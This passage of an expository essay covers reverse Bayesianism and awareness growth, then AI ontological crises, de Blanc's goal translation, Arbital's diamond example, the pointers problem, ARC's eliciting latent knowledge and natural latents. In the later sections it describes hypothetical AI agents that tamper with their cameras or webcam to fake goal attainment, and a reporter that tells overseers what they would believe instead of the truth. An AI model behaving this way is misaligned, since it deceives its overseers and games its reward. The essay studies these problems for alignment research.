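If the filmgoer decides that a drama has a probability of 0.2, the remaining 0.8 is split between thrillers and comedies in the old ratio of 3 to 2, giving 0.48 and 0.32. The rule is called *reverse Bayesianism* because Bayes' rule would undo the change if she later ruled out a drama, returning the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. When a discovery splits states instead of adding any, a group of finer states replaces each old state, and the rule applies to these groups.

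They derive the rule from two main conditions on preference. The first is that the agent ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as it did before, so those outcomes can keep their utilities. The second is related to the sure-thing principle and applies when the agent discovers a new outcome. If two acts have the same results in every new state, the agent should rank them as it did when it knew only the old states. In a later paper with the same main title, *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

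The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory has a similar limitation, since it does not determine which probabilities to start with.

That is a fair reply, but the filmgoer's decision can depend on the probability and utility of a drama, and reverse Bayesianism doesn't determine either. Suppose that a thriller has a utility of 6 for her, a comedy 3 and an evening at home 4.5. Before she thinks of dramas, going out has an expected utility of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, so she goes. If a drama has a probability of 0.2 and a utility of d, the expected utility of going out is 0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2d, and she should go only if d is above 3.3. If its probability is 0.05, she should go unless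 d is below −1.2.

### When a discovery favours one of the old possibilities

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios is often a mistake. In one of their examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him.

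Suppose he had given an affair a probability of 0.9 and a warm friendship 0.1, and now thinks there is an even chance of a party, which only warm friends would plan. The probability of an affair falls to 0.45, friendship without a party falls to 0.05, and friendship with a party gets 0.5. Friendship now has a total probability of 0.55, so the odds of an affair against friendship have gone from 9 to 1 to 9 to 11. His new probabilities are sensible, but they break the rule if it applies to "affair" and "friendship".

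A defender could adopt a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call *Awareness Rigidity*. It requires only that the old probabilities stay the same on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. The man satisfies this rule, because the probability of an affair if there is no party is still 0.45/0.5 = 0.9.

The filmgoer can break even Awareness Rigidity. When she realises that the difficulty of the dialogue matters, it also occurs to her that the cinema's owner is simple-minded and probably chose a film with easy dialogue. She associates easy dialogue with thrillers, so she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. But she has only split her old possibilities and is still certain that one of them is true, so the rule requires their probabilities to stay the same.

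Two cases in Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* suggest that another rule would not do better, because the old probabilities don't contain enough information. In the first, a guest in a shared flat hears singing from the shower and thinks it is either the landlord or Bob, the only tenant she has thought of. She then realizes that there may be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and an onlooker who believes that the tails side always shows a lion learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The new probabilities below are illustrative.

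| Case | Old probabilities | Sensible new probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Singer in the shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, another tenant 0.2 |
| Coin toss | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

The guest should keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, which makes it more likely than before that the singer is a tenant. The onlooker should keep heads and tails equally likely, which makes a lion less likely than before. Yet the two cases have the same form. At first, "Bob" and "a tenant" are equivalent for the guest, as "lion" and "tails" are for the onlooker. If they kept all their old probability ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" would both stay at 0.5, as would "lion" and "tails", leaving no probability for the new possibilities.

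One reply is that the propositions have changed. Perhaps "they are having an affair" means something different to the man once he has thought of the party, so he is no longer comparing the same two propositions. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and Mahtani warns that if every discovery replaced all the old propositions, reverse Bayesianism would have no content.

Another reply divides the change into two steps. The agent first adds the new possibility, keeping the ratios between the old probabilities, and only then revises how likely it thinks the old possibilities are. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens between the steps to justify the second. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also proposes two stages, but his are revising what the agent is aware of and extending its beliefs. He argues that Mahtani's cases show we need a theory of the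 first before we can state a rule for the second. This looks right for the singer and the coin. The guest has to hold "landlord" and "Bob" fixed, while the onlooker has to hold "heads" and "tails" fixed, and reverse Bayesianism gives sensible results once someone has chosen what to hold fixed.

Mahtani concludes instead that people often have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. If the guest is visiting for the first time and the place looks like communal housing, she will be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, but if she is a close friend who has often stayed in the small flat, she will be astonished. She had not thought of another tenant in either case, so something else about her state of mind must explain the difference. If she had a probability for another tenant all along, an unfamiliar tone in the singing could bring the possibility to mind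 and raise its probability, and Bayes' rule would apply as usual.

This account explains everyday oversights well, but it implies that many of them aren't cases of real unawareness. Mahtani doesn't extend it to radically new concepts. Another of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples is special relativity. Learning of the theory changed how likely physicists thought it was that everyone would measure the same speed of light, however fast they were moving. It would be strange to say that nineteenth-century physicists had a hidden probability for the theory.

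Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule requires an agent to keep its old beliefs when it discovers a new possibility. The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities should stay the same if the discovery has no bearing on how they compare. For example, a tenant who realises that her landlord might sell the flat has no reason to change her mind about whether the neighbours in a flat she might buy are noisy. But she has to judge whether the discovery is relevant.

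### What happens to the value of a split outcome

Karni and Vierø's agent adds new outcomes to its list and leaves the old ones as they were. An agent can also find, as the filmgoer did with French thrillers, that an old outcome, *o*, comes in two forms, *o*₁ and *o*₂. If its estimate of *o* as a whole does not change, the new utilities must satisfy

U(o) = P(o₁ | o) · U(o₁) + P(o₂ | o) · U(o₂).

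Suppose that *o* had a utility of 10, and that its two forms have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If both forms are worth 10, the average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10. If the first is worth 12 and the second 2, the average is still 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. Infinitely many other pairs of utilities also average 10, including 25 for the first form and −50 for the second.

The first two solutions lead to different choices once the agent can influence which form it gets. An agent with utilities of 10 and 10 should refuse to exchange *o*₂ for something worth 5, while an agent with utilities of 12 and 2 should accept the exchange.

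The formula also works only if the two forms occur in the same proportions whatever the agent does. Suppose a second act also leads to *o* but makes the two forms equally likely. Both acts were worth 10 in the old model, but with utilities of 12 and 2, the second is now worth 7. Both acts can stay at 10 only if the agent values both forms at 10, which means it doesn't care about the new distinction. An agent that does care has to change how it ranks some acts it had already compared. Savage's small worlds can go wrong for a similar reason, because they give a prize one average value where its worth varies.

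### Does the old value have to be kept?

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent's utilities at any one time satisfy the formula automatically. The further demand is that the discovery should not change U(o). In a passage that Mahtani quotes, the philosopher Richard Bradley argues that discovering a finer distinction is not in itself a reason to think differently about the broad possibilities it divides, so their probabilities should stay the same. The argument seems to apply equally well to their utilities, so it would support the further demand.

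The filmgoer's case casts doubt on it for utilities too. Perhaps she valued a French thriller at 10 because she was picturing one she could follow. When she notices that the dialogue may be difficult, she gives an easy thriller 10 and a difficult one 2, which brings the average down to 8.4. Her taste in films has not changed, but she had been applying the value of an easy thriller to both kinds. To keep the average at 10, she would have to raise the value of an easy thriller to 12, and so like easy thrillers more because she had noticed that some are difficult.

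A defender could limit the demand to cases where the old estimate was sound. But the agent would then have to decide whether it was, and it can't use the old utility function to do so. An agent that wants to change its goal could always claim to have misjudged the outcome.

According to a familiar argument, people who plan to violate Bayes' rule expose themselves to bets that are certain to lose them money. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a similar argument could support a general rule for revising beliefs when new possibilities are discovered, since nobody can plan a response to a discovery they do not foresee. The same difficulty would arise for a rule for revising utilities.

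Steele and Stefánsson also mention a more modest reading of Bayes' rule, on which it describes what it is for beliefs to remain stable and doesn't imply that an agent who departs from it is irrational. The formula for split outcomes makes good sense on this reading, as a description of an agent that has kept its estimate of *o*. If an agent violates the formula, it has revised that estimate, and we can ask whether it had a good reason, as the filmgoer did.

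### When an incomplete model is good enough

An agent does not need to discover every possibility if the missing ones would make no difference to its decision. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, identify two conditions that together guarantee this. One concerns utility. Let *u*₁ be the utility of the part of the world that the agent considers, and *u*₂ the utility of the rest. The utility of the whole must be

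u = u₁ + u₂ + k · u₁ · u₂,

where k is a constant, and 1 + k·u₁ and 1 + k·u₂ are always positive. The other condition is that the events the agent considers are statistically independent of those it does not.

The proof depends on a rearrangement, 1 + k·u = (1 + k·u₁)(1 + k·u₂). Because the two kinds of event are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The agent can therefore make the best choice in its own part of the world without knowing anything about the other factor. If k is zero, the two utilities add up, and independence is unnecessary.

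Grant and Quiggin's example of a suitable utility function is u(c) = 1 − e^(−αc), where c is an amount of money and α measures caution. Someone with this function has the same attitude to a gamble however rich she is. Suppose she owns a house in Houston and is considering flood insurance. A flood has a probability of 0.1 and would cost her $100,000. If α is 1 when money is counted in units of $100,000, she should pay up to about $15,900 for full cover.

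Suppose she also has a one-in-ten chance of losing her job, which would cost her $200,000, and she has not considered this. If the job loss is independent of floods, $15,900 is still the right limit. But if she would lose her job exactly when there is a flood, because the same storm would close her employer, she should pay up to about $57,400, since the insurance pays out just when she is poorest. Using her small model, she would wrongly refuse a policy priced at $30,000, even though the model has the right probability of a flood and the right cost of repairs.

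Grant and Quiggin extend the result to an agent whose awareness grows over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, the agent never has reason to regret its choices, except in light of information it received later. Telling it about missing possibilities would then only give it more to calculate. If the conditions fail, telling it about those possibilities may improve its choices.

They admit that the conditions are "quite stringent". The agent also cannot easily check them, because they concern its attitudes to things it has not thought of. The homeowner cannot ask whether floods are independent of losing her job until she has thought of losing it. Huttegger (2017), in *Inductive Learning in Small and Large Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion about learning. An agent can apply Bayesian methods to whatever information it has, but success within those limits does not show that its way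 of learning is rational in a larger setting.

### Leaving room for something else

An agent that suspects its list is incomplete could add a last entry, "something else", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. Abner Shimony suggested something of this kind in 1970, and several others have since built it into their models. If the filmgoer's list had been "thriller, comedy or something else", discovering dramas would only have split the last entry.

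Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a catch-all that covers everything it has missed. To understand "all the others", it would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, which it lacks. They also point out that some people don't suspect they are missing anything, so a model of how such people reason should not include a catch-all. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that catch-alls are not defective. On her view, all awareness growth is refinement, an increase in the ability to tell possibilities apart, and orthodox Bayesianism can accommodate it without amendment.

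Steele and Stefánsson do accept a more limited, *subjective* catch-all, which stands for whatever the agent thinks it may have left out. They compare it to the thought that "some unusual road incident" might delay a journey to work. The traveller doesn't specify the incident because the details don't matter to her, whereas an agent with a catch-all would like to specify the details but can't.

Assigning a utility to a catch-all is harder. An ordinary outcome gets its utility from the agent's preferences between gambles that offer it as a prize, and a prize that nobody can describe is hard to compare with anything. Karni and Vierø (2014) nevertheless develop a theory in which an agent's choices reveal both how likely the agent thinks it is to discover an unknown outcome and how good or bad it expects that outcome to be, even though the outcome may not exist.

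Steele and Stefánsson describe how this could work for a policy-maker who is considering solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Suppose she expects going ahead to be better than holding back by 10 units of utility if one of the possibilities on her list is true, but she still prefers to hold back because she fears something she has not thought of. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.05, she must expect going ahead to be worse by more than 190 units in that case, since 0.95 × 10 = 0.05 × 190. If she gives it a probability of 0.2, she need only expect going ahead to be worse by more than 40 units. Her caution is therefore compatible with maximising expected utility, but we cannot tell from this preference alone whether she considers a surprise likely or just terrible.

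The method fails if the policy-maker suspects that every possibility on her list covers cases she has not distinguished, because she then has no fully described cases to compare with the rest. Even when the method works, it is more useful to an observer than to her, because the observer can infer a utility from her decision to hold back, while she needs that utility to make the decision.

She could look to experience instead. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people should expect surprises in new or complicated situations, and report that Grant and Quiggin, in later work, base the probability of a catch-all on how often the agent has overlooked things before. Such a record is less helpful for estimating the catch-all's utility, because new technologies have brought both good and bad surprises. The early industrialists did not foresee that their machines would change the climate, and most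 people in the late 1960s did not foresee that linking computers together would let people look up most of human knowledge on a device they carry in their pocket.

Suppose the policy-maker assigns a utility of −5 to the unknown effects of geoengineering. This could be the average of a benefit worth 10 and a disaster worth −20, each equally likely, or of many other combinations. When she learns what one of the effects is, she has to split the catch-all, and its old utility constrains the utilities of the new outcomes as loosely as 10 constrained the values of *o*₁ and *o*₂. A catch-all also works only if the other outcomes in the model still make sense, so it would not have helped the child who stopped believing in Father Christmas's list.

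## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Writers on AI call the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world its *ontology*. They say an agent is in an *ontological crisis* if its goal is defined in an ontology that it has abandoned for a better one, like the child who stops believing in Father Christmas's list.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduces the problem by describing an agent that has learned classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, so its new model may not include them. The old utility function is undefined on the new model's states, and the agent cannot plan until its goal is translated.

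Programmers could avoid the problem by writing a new utility function for each new model they design, but they might not understand a model that the agent had learned from experience well enough to do this. De Blanc therefore looks for a systematic way to translate a goal from a simple model that programmers understand into any later model.

### A map from the new states to the old

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each observation depends on the new state. The old and new models have different states. They share the same actions and observations because those depend on the agent's motors and sensors.

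For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

The translation is a map, φ, from new states to old ones. It is stochastic, which means that it may divide a new state among several old ones. If φ(t | s) is the probability with which the new state s corresponds to the old state t, the translated utility function is

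U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U₀(t).

De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to a one-to-one match. He expects two good models to be similar because both describe the same reality.

To find φ, he adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best allows each model to simulate the other. The old model simulates an action in the new model in three steps:

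1. φ converts the new state into old states.
2. The old model predicts what the action will do.
3. ψ converts the prediction back into new states.

The old model should be able to simulate the new one, with results close to what the new model predicts directly, and the new model should be able to simulate the old one in the same way. States converted from one model to the other should also lead to the right observations.

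De Blanc measures the error by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares a probability distribution P with an approximation Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i)).

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical. It grows as Q assigns less probability to outcomes that are likely under P, and it is infinite if Q assigns zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. If P assigns a result probability 1 and Q assigns it 1/2, the divergence is one bit.

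To compare two tables, he adds up the divergences for all the starting states. He then chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where an expression such as ψT₀ˣφ means applying φ first, then the old model's table for action x, then ψ. The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse.

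### The corridor with five places

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while the other places have a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

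His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the error. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column is an added example, in which the four old places have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Corresponding old place | New utility, goal at right end | New utility, old places worth 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
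| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent should therefore go to the new right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions that someone might, at a stretch, tell it to stand one step short, where the old corridor would have stopped. The observations rule this out because the agent sees the right end at the fifth place, not the fourth. Matching the fourth new place to the old right end would predict the wrong observation and make the error infinite.

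The simulation works perfectly in some cases. If the agent moves right from the fourth place, φ converts its position to the old third place, the old model moves it to the old right end, and ψ converts that to the fifth place, which is correct. The simulation is less accurate in the middle. If the agent moves right from the third place, it should reach the fourth, but the same procedure assigns a probability of only about 0.36 to the fourth place and about 0.5 to the fifth. That adds about 1.5 bits to the error.

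De Blanc observes that converting a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old places, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but not for all the new ones. The middle place in the new model returns to itself with a probability of only 0.28, and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. Some information has to be lost because the old model has four places and the new one has five.

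The loss does no harm when only the right end matters, but it can affect other goals. Suppose each step reduces the agent's utility by 0.7, and the four old places are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. In the old corridor, each step to the right gained 1, so an agent at the left end would walk all the way. With the translated utilities, the two middle steps gain only 0.5 each. Walking to the end is now worth 3 − 2.8 = 0.2, while stopping after one step is worth 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the agent stops at the second place. If its new utilities had risen evenly from 0 to 3, it would still have walked to the end. The uneven steps come from averaging the values of two old places and have no basis in the old goal.

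### What the map leaves undecided

The program found several *local optima*, which are pairs of maps that no small change improves but that may not be the best. An agent that stopped at a poor one would translate its goal poorly. Trying more starting points makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. De Blanc also says that his method would take too much computation for large models.

More than one map may achieve the smallest possible error. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms that look the same, and can either stay or cross to the other room. Its goal is to stay with a patient who is asleep in the east room. It then adopts a new model that also has two rooms. Matching east with east gives an error of zero, but so does matching east with west, because the rooms differ only in their value to the agent. If the agent is in the east room, it stays there under the first map and leaves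 the patient under the second. Requiring the map to preserve the agent's beliefs about where it is would fix this example, but de Blanc's formula uses only the tables of movements and observations.

The translated utility function also treats new distinctions as unimportant. If φ sends two new states to the same old state, both get that state's utility, as in the solution for split outcomes that gives both forms the old value. The filmgoer would value easy and difficult French thrillers equally. She could prefer one to the other only by changing her utility function after the translation, and the method has no step for that.

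Since each new utility is an average of old ones, an agent whose goal is translated this way can never discover a state it values more than the best old state or less than the worst. The filmgoer valued thrillers at 6 and comedies at 3, so a drama would have to be worth between 3 and 6.

Readers raised other objections in an online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which changes if the two distributions are swapped. It is usually justified as a measure of the information lost by using a false distribution in place of a true one. That justification suits the half of the formula that compares simulations with the new model, but the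 other half treats the old model as true, although the agent has just rejected it.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and wrote that he hoped to begin work on the subject rather than settle it. The corridor example shows that a goal can carry over to a new model without anyone translating it by hand, but it is a favourable case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal.

### Goals about what the agent perceives

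An agent's sensors stay the same when its theory of the world changes, so a programmer could avoid ontological crises by defining the goal over sensory inputs. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has a goal of this kind. It considers every computable explanation of its inputs and chooses actions to maximise a reward signal, which is one of those inputs. It can switch from classical to quantum physics without changing its goal.

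De Blanc rejects this solution because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. He would rather put the desired effects in the utility function than rely on an external system that the agent may try to manipulate. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives an example. If AIXI's goal were to receive pictures of diamonds, it could take control of its webcam and show itself pictures without making any diamonds.

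The objection applies only if the agent can interfere with its sensors. The corridor agent can see the right end only by going there, so a goal about what it sees would work as well as a goal about where it is. A capable agent that can act on its own cameras could make them show the right end without going there.

### Looking for diamonds in an unfamiliar model

A thought experiment on Arbital is about how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The example is useful because the goal seems easy to define as maximizing the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms.

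The first difficulty is finding diamonds in the agent's model. AIXI's explanations are arbitrary computer programs that predict its inputs. One of them might contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for locating carbon in the program or counting it. A programmer can interpret only the program's predictions about the webcam.

Suppose the programmers therefore allow only explanations in which the universe consists of classical atoms, as physicists described them around 1900. They can then count the diamonds in any future the agent considers. But when the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics, it cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because the programmers have ruled out that explanation. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the webcam shows. The agent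 then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do.

This agent never has an ontological crisis, because its beliefs and its goal share one ontology and it reinterprets every discovery in those terms instead of abandoning them. This is an objection to de Blanc's opening example, in which the agent has somehow replaced its model. Avoiding the crisis does not make the agent safe, since its goal keeps a precise meaning that no longer has anything to do with real diamonds. Arbital notes that an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves the same as one that values all such universes equally, so it acts as if it did not care what happens in them.

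De Blanc expected that, in practice, programmers would give an agent many possible ontologies, write a utility function for one of them, and translate it into all the others before switching the agent on. The agent could then change its mind about physics and already have a utility function for the new ontology, provided it was on the list. But the list would have to include the right physics, or something close to it, and the programmers may not know what that is.

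An agent that can adopt nuclear physics needs to redefine its goal. Arbital calls this *utility rebinding* and had no general formula for it. The obvious redefinition is that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons. This definition counts a diamond made of carbon-14, which the old goal neither included nor ruled out. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but its two extra neutrons make it heavier, and it slowly decays into nitrogen. A definition that also required six neutrons would exclude it.

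Arbital compares translating a goal into a new model of the world to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. People used to valuing whole human minds learn that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Redefining "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities implicitly decides how much chimpanzees matter, but the facts about brains don't determine which redefinition is right.

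Such changes can happen without new physics. A realistic agent would think of an aeroplane in terms of wings when studying how it flies and in terms of atoms when studying its paint. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about quarks, and its utility function could then stop referring to diamonds.

Arbital suggests restricting the agent to explanations in a language that people can inspect, such as a network of causes and effects. A program could then search the agent's model for diamonds, either by their structure or as the usual cause of labelled pictures of diamonds, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. The agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases. But it would also need to find the programmers in the new model, and it could lose track of them just as it lost track of carbon.

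A commenter on the article thinks the problem comes from the toy example, which tempts people to define diamond by hand. An agent that learned the word "programmer" from experience could use the same learning method under its new physics, or its idea of a programmer might simply adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a good reply to the worry that the agent couldn't find any programmers. It doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond, because an agent that learned the word from ordinary diamonds has had no examples of the new kind.

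### Values about things that have to be inferred

*Latent variables* are things in a model that the agent infers instead of observing directly. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. A person sees patterns of light but cares about trees and other people. She also cares about the things themselves, not just her estimates of them. For example, she wants a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, even though she may never find out whether the friend is.

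This makes it hard for an AI system to help her. Using her model of the world may lead it to make bad predictions, but a better model may not contain the things she cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Making her believe that they are happy would not satisfy her wish, but no ghosts exist to be made happy.

The problem is to say what, if anything, a latent variable in one model corresponds to in the world or in another model. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. He argues that it will be unclear what it would mean for an AI system to learn a person's values until someone solves this problem.

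The problem remains if a system asks people to judge results. Someone shown pictures of possible worlds may fail to notice a genocide in a distant country, and rank a world lower only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system could conclude that she prefers genocides that nobody reports. Asking her to rank the system's actions instead would work only if she could predict their effects and her model of the world could represent them. The models of people who lived before modern science could not represent genetic engineering, for example.

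Her behaviour would not reveal all her values either, even if she were a perfect maximiser of expected utility. She may care about people whose lives she will never affect, and none of her choices will show how much she cares.

Wentworth thinks that some latent variables do have counterparts. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. An observer with very different concepts could notice the same pattern because it helps with prediction. The concept of a ghost refers to no such pattern, so values that rest on a mistake are the hardest to translate. To translate them, someone has to decide what the person would want if she knew better, rather than just report what she wants.

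### Translating a model or imitating a person

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied a version of the problem in which a trained AI system has the better model and its human overseers have the older one. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between the two models.

In the main example of Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose forecast looks best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering in order to forecast the video correctly. The researchers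 want to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the right answer. At least two kinds of reporter would then do equally well:

- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every position in space, the translator finds the position of the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
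- A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person would believe after seeing them.

The reporters give different answers only when people would be fooled, which is when an honest answer matters most. If people mislabel training examples, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes.

In de Blanc's terms, the direct translator is a map from the new states to the old ones. His method would score it on every movement in the model, whereas ordinary training scores only the answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalties based on how the reporter works. One penalises complexity, because translating seems simpler than simulating a whole person. But the translator has to become more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the human simulator stays the same size, so for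 a large enough model the penalty would favour the simulator. A penalty for computation time has a similar weakness, but they are less sure it fails, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

ARC wanted a method that works in the worst case, so it rejected any strategy that could fail in some possible situation, however unlikely. Its counterexamples show that training on easy questions does not guarantee an honest reporter, but they do not show that it usually produces a dishonest one.

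The researchers do not expect the mismatch to look like de Blanc's. They consider a difference in basic physics a useful illustration but an unlikely case. A system might instead predict society using principles that never mention individual people. They fear most that it might use concepts that are as detailed as human ones but match them poorly. They were unsure whether matching concepts accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of getting a system to report what it has inferred.

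### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent can be certain that a latent variable in its model has a counterpart in another agent's model. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. These might be two regions of a gas, or the same region at two times. The theory assumes that

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe in X₁ and X₂, and divide the observations between the two parts in the same way; and
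- each agent's latent variable fully explains the connection between the parts. Once its value is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.

The second assumption is called *mediation*. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either part alone is enough to determine its value. For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from any one region, and once it is known, the exact positions of the molecules in one region give almost no information about those in a distant one.

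Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. One half of the proof is short in the exact case:

1. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals some function f₁(X₁), and also some function f₂(X₂).
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Bob's variable is known. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
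3. But these are always equal. Two quantities can be both independent and equal only if neither can vary.
4. So once the value of Bob's variable is known, Alice's is fixed.

For the other half, suppose that Alice has the guarantee. Bob may use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob may also use X₂, so Alice's variable must be a function of X₂ too, and therefore satisfies redundancy. If both agents have natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the two carry the same information.

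The theorem also holds approximately. The paper measures the errors by *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty that remains, which is one bit for a fair coin flip. In its example, Carol initially considers every possible bias of a coin equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, so the second batch of flips leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result. The coin's bias fully explains the connection between the batches. It follows that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

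### Where the guarantee runs out

Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. Nothing about one report can be inferred with certainty from the other, so no informative variable satisfies redundancy exactly. Using the first station's report as the latent variable satisfies mediation, but 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it remain after seeing the second station's report, almost half the uncertainty of a coin toss. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if either observation is enough to determine some shared feature and the observations are independent given that feature.

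Wentworth and Lorell think that useful natural latents are common anyway. They point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests they had already picked out the likely meanings. They also cite research that found recognisable human concepts inside neural networks, and similar representations in different networks. This is encouraging evidence about the systems people have built so far. But those systems learned mostly from text and pictures that people made, so it is weaker evidence about a system that learned from other data.

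The assumption that both agents make the same predictions seriously restricts the theorem's use for ontological crises. Agents often change their models because the old one predicted something wrongly. In de Blanc's corridor, the old model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will see the right end after three moves, while the new model predicts four, so the theorem does not apply to those observations. It can apply to an old theory only in the areas where that theory's predictions were right, as Newton's were for most everyday motion.

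A related problem arises with the vault. Suppose X₁ is what the camera shows and X₂ is what a scale under the diamond measures. When nobody interferes, either one reveals whether the diamond is there. If a thief can fake the video, the camera alone no longer reveals this, so redundancy fails in the cases ARC worries about. Researchers could look for parts of the world that the thief cannot fake, but they would have to know which parts those are.

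The theorem also does not show how to find the function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a June 2026 post by someone learning the theory, criticizes its proponents' writing for having big gaps and too few precisely worked examples.

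### A proof that failed and its replacement

Redundancy does not allow any noise in the latent variable. A looser definition requires only that once one part of the world is known, the other gives no further information about the variable. Latents that meet this definition are called *stochastic* natural latents. They can include noise, and they are easier to find in data. To find them, a researcher can look for three variables, each of which fully explains the connection between the other two.

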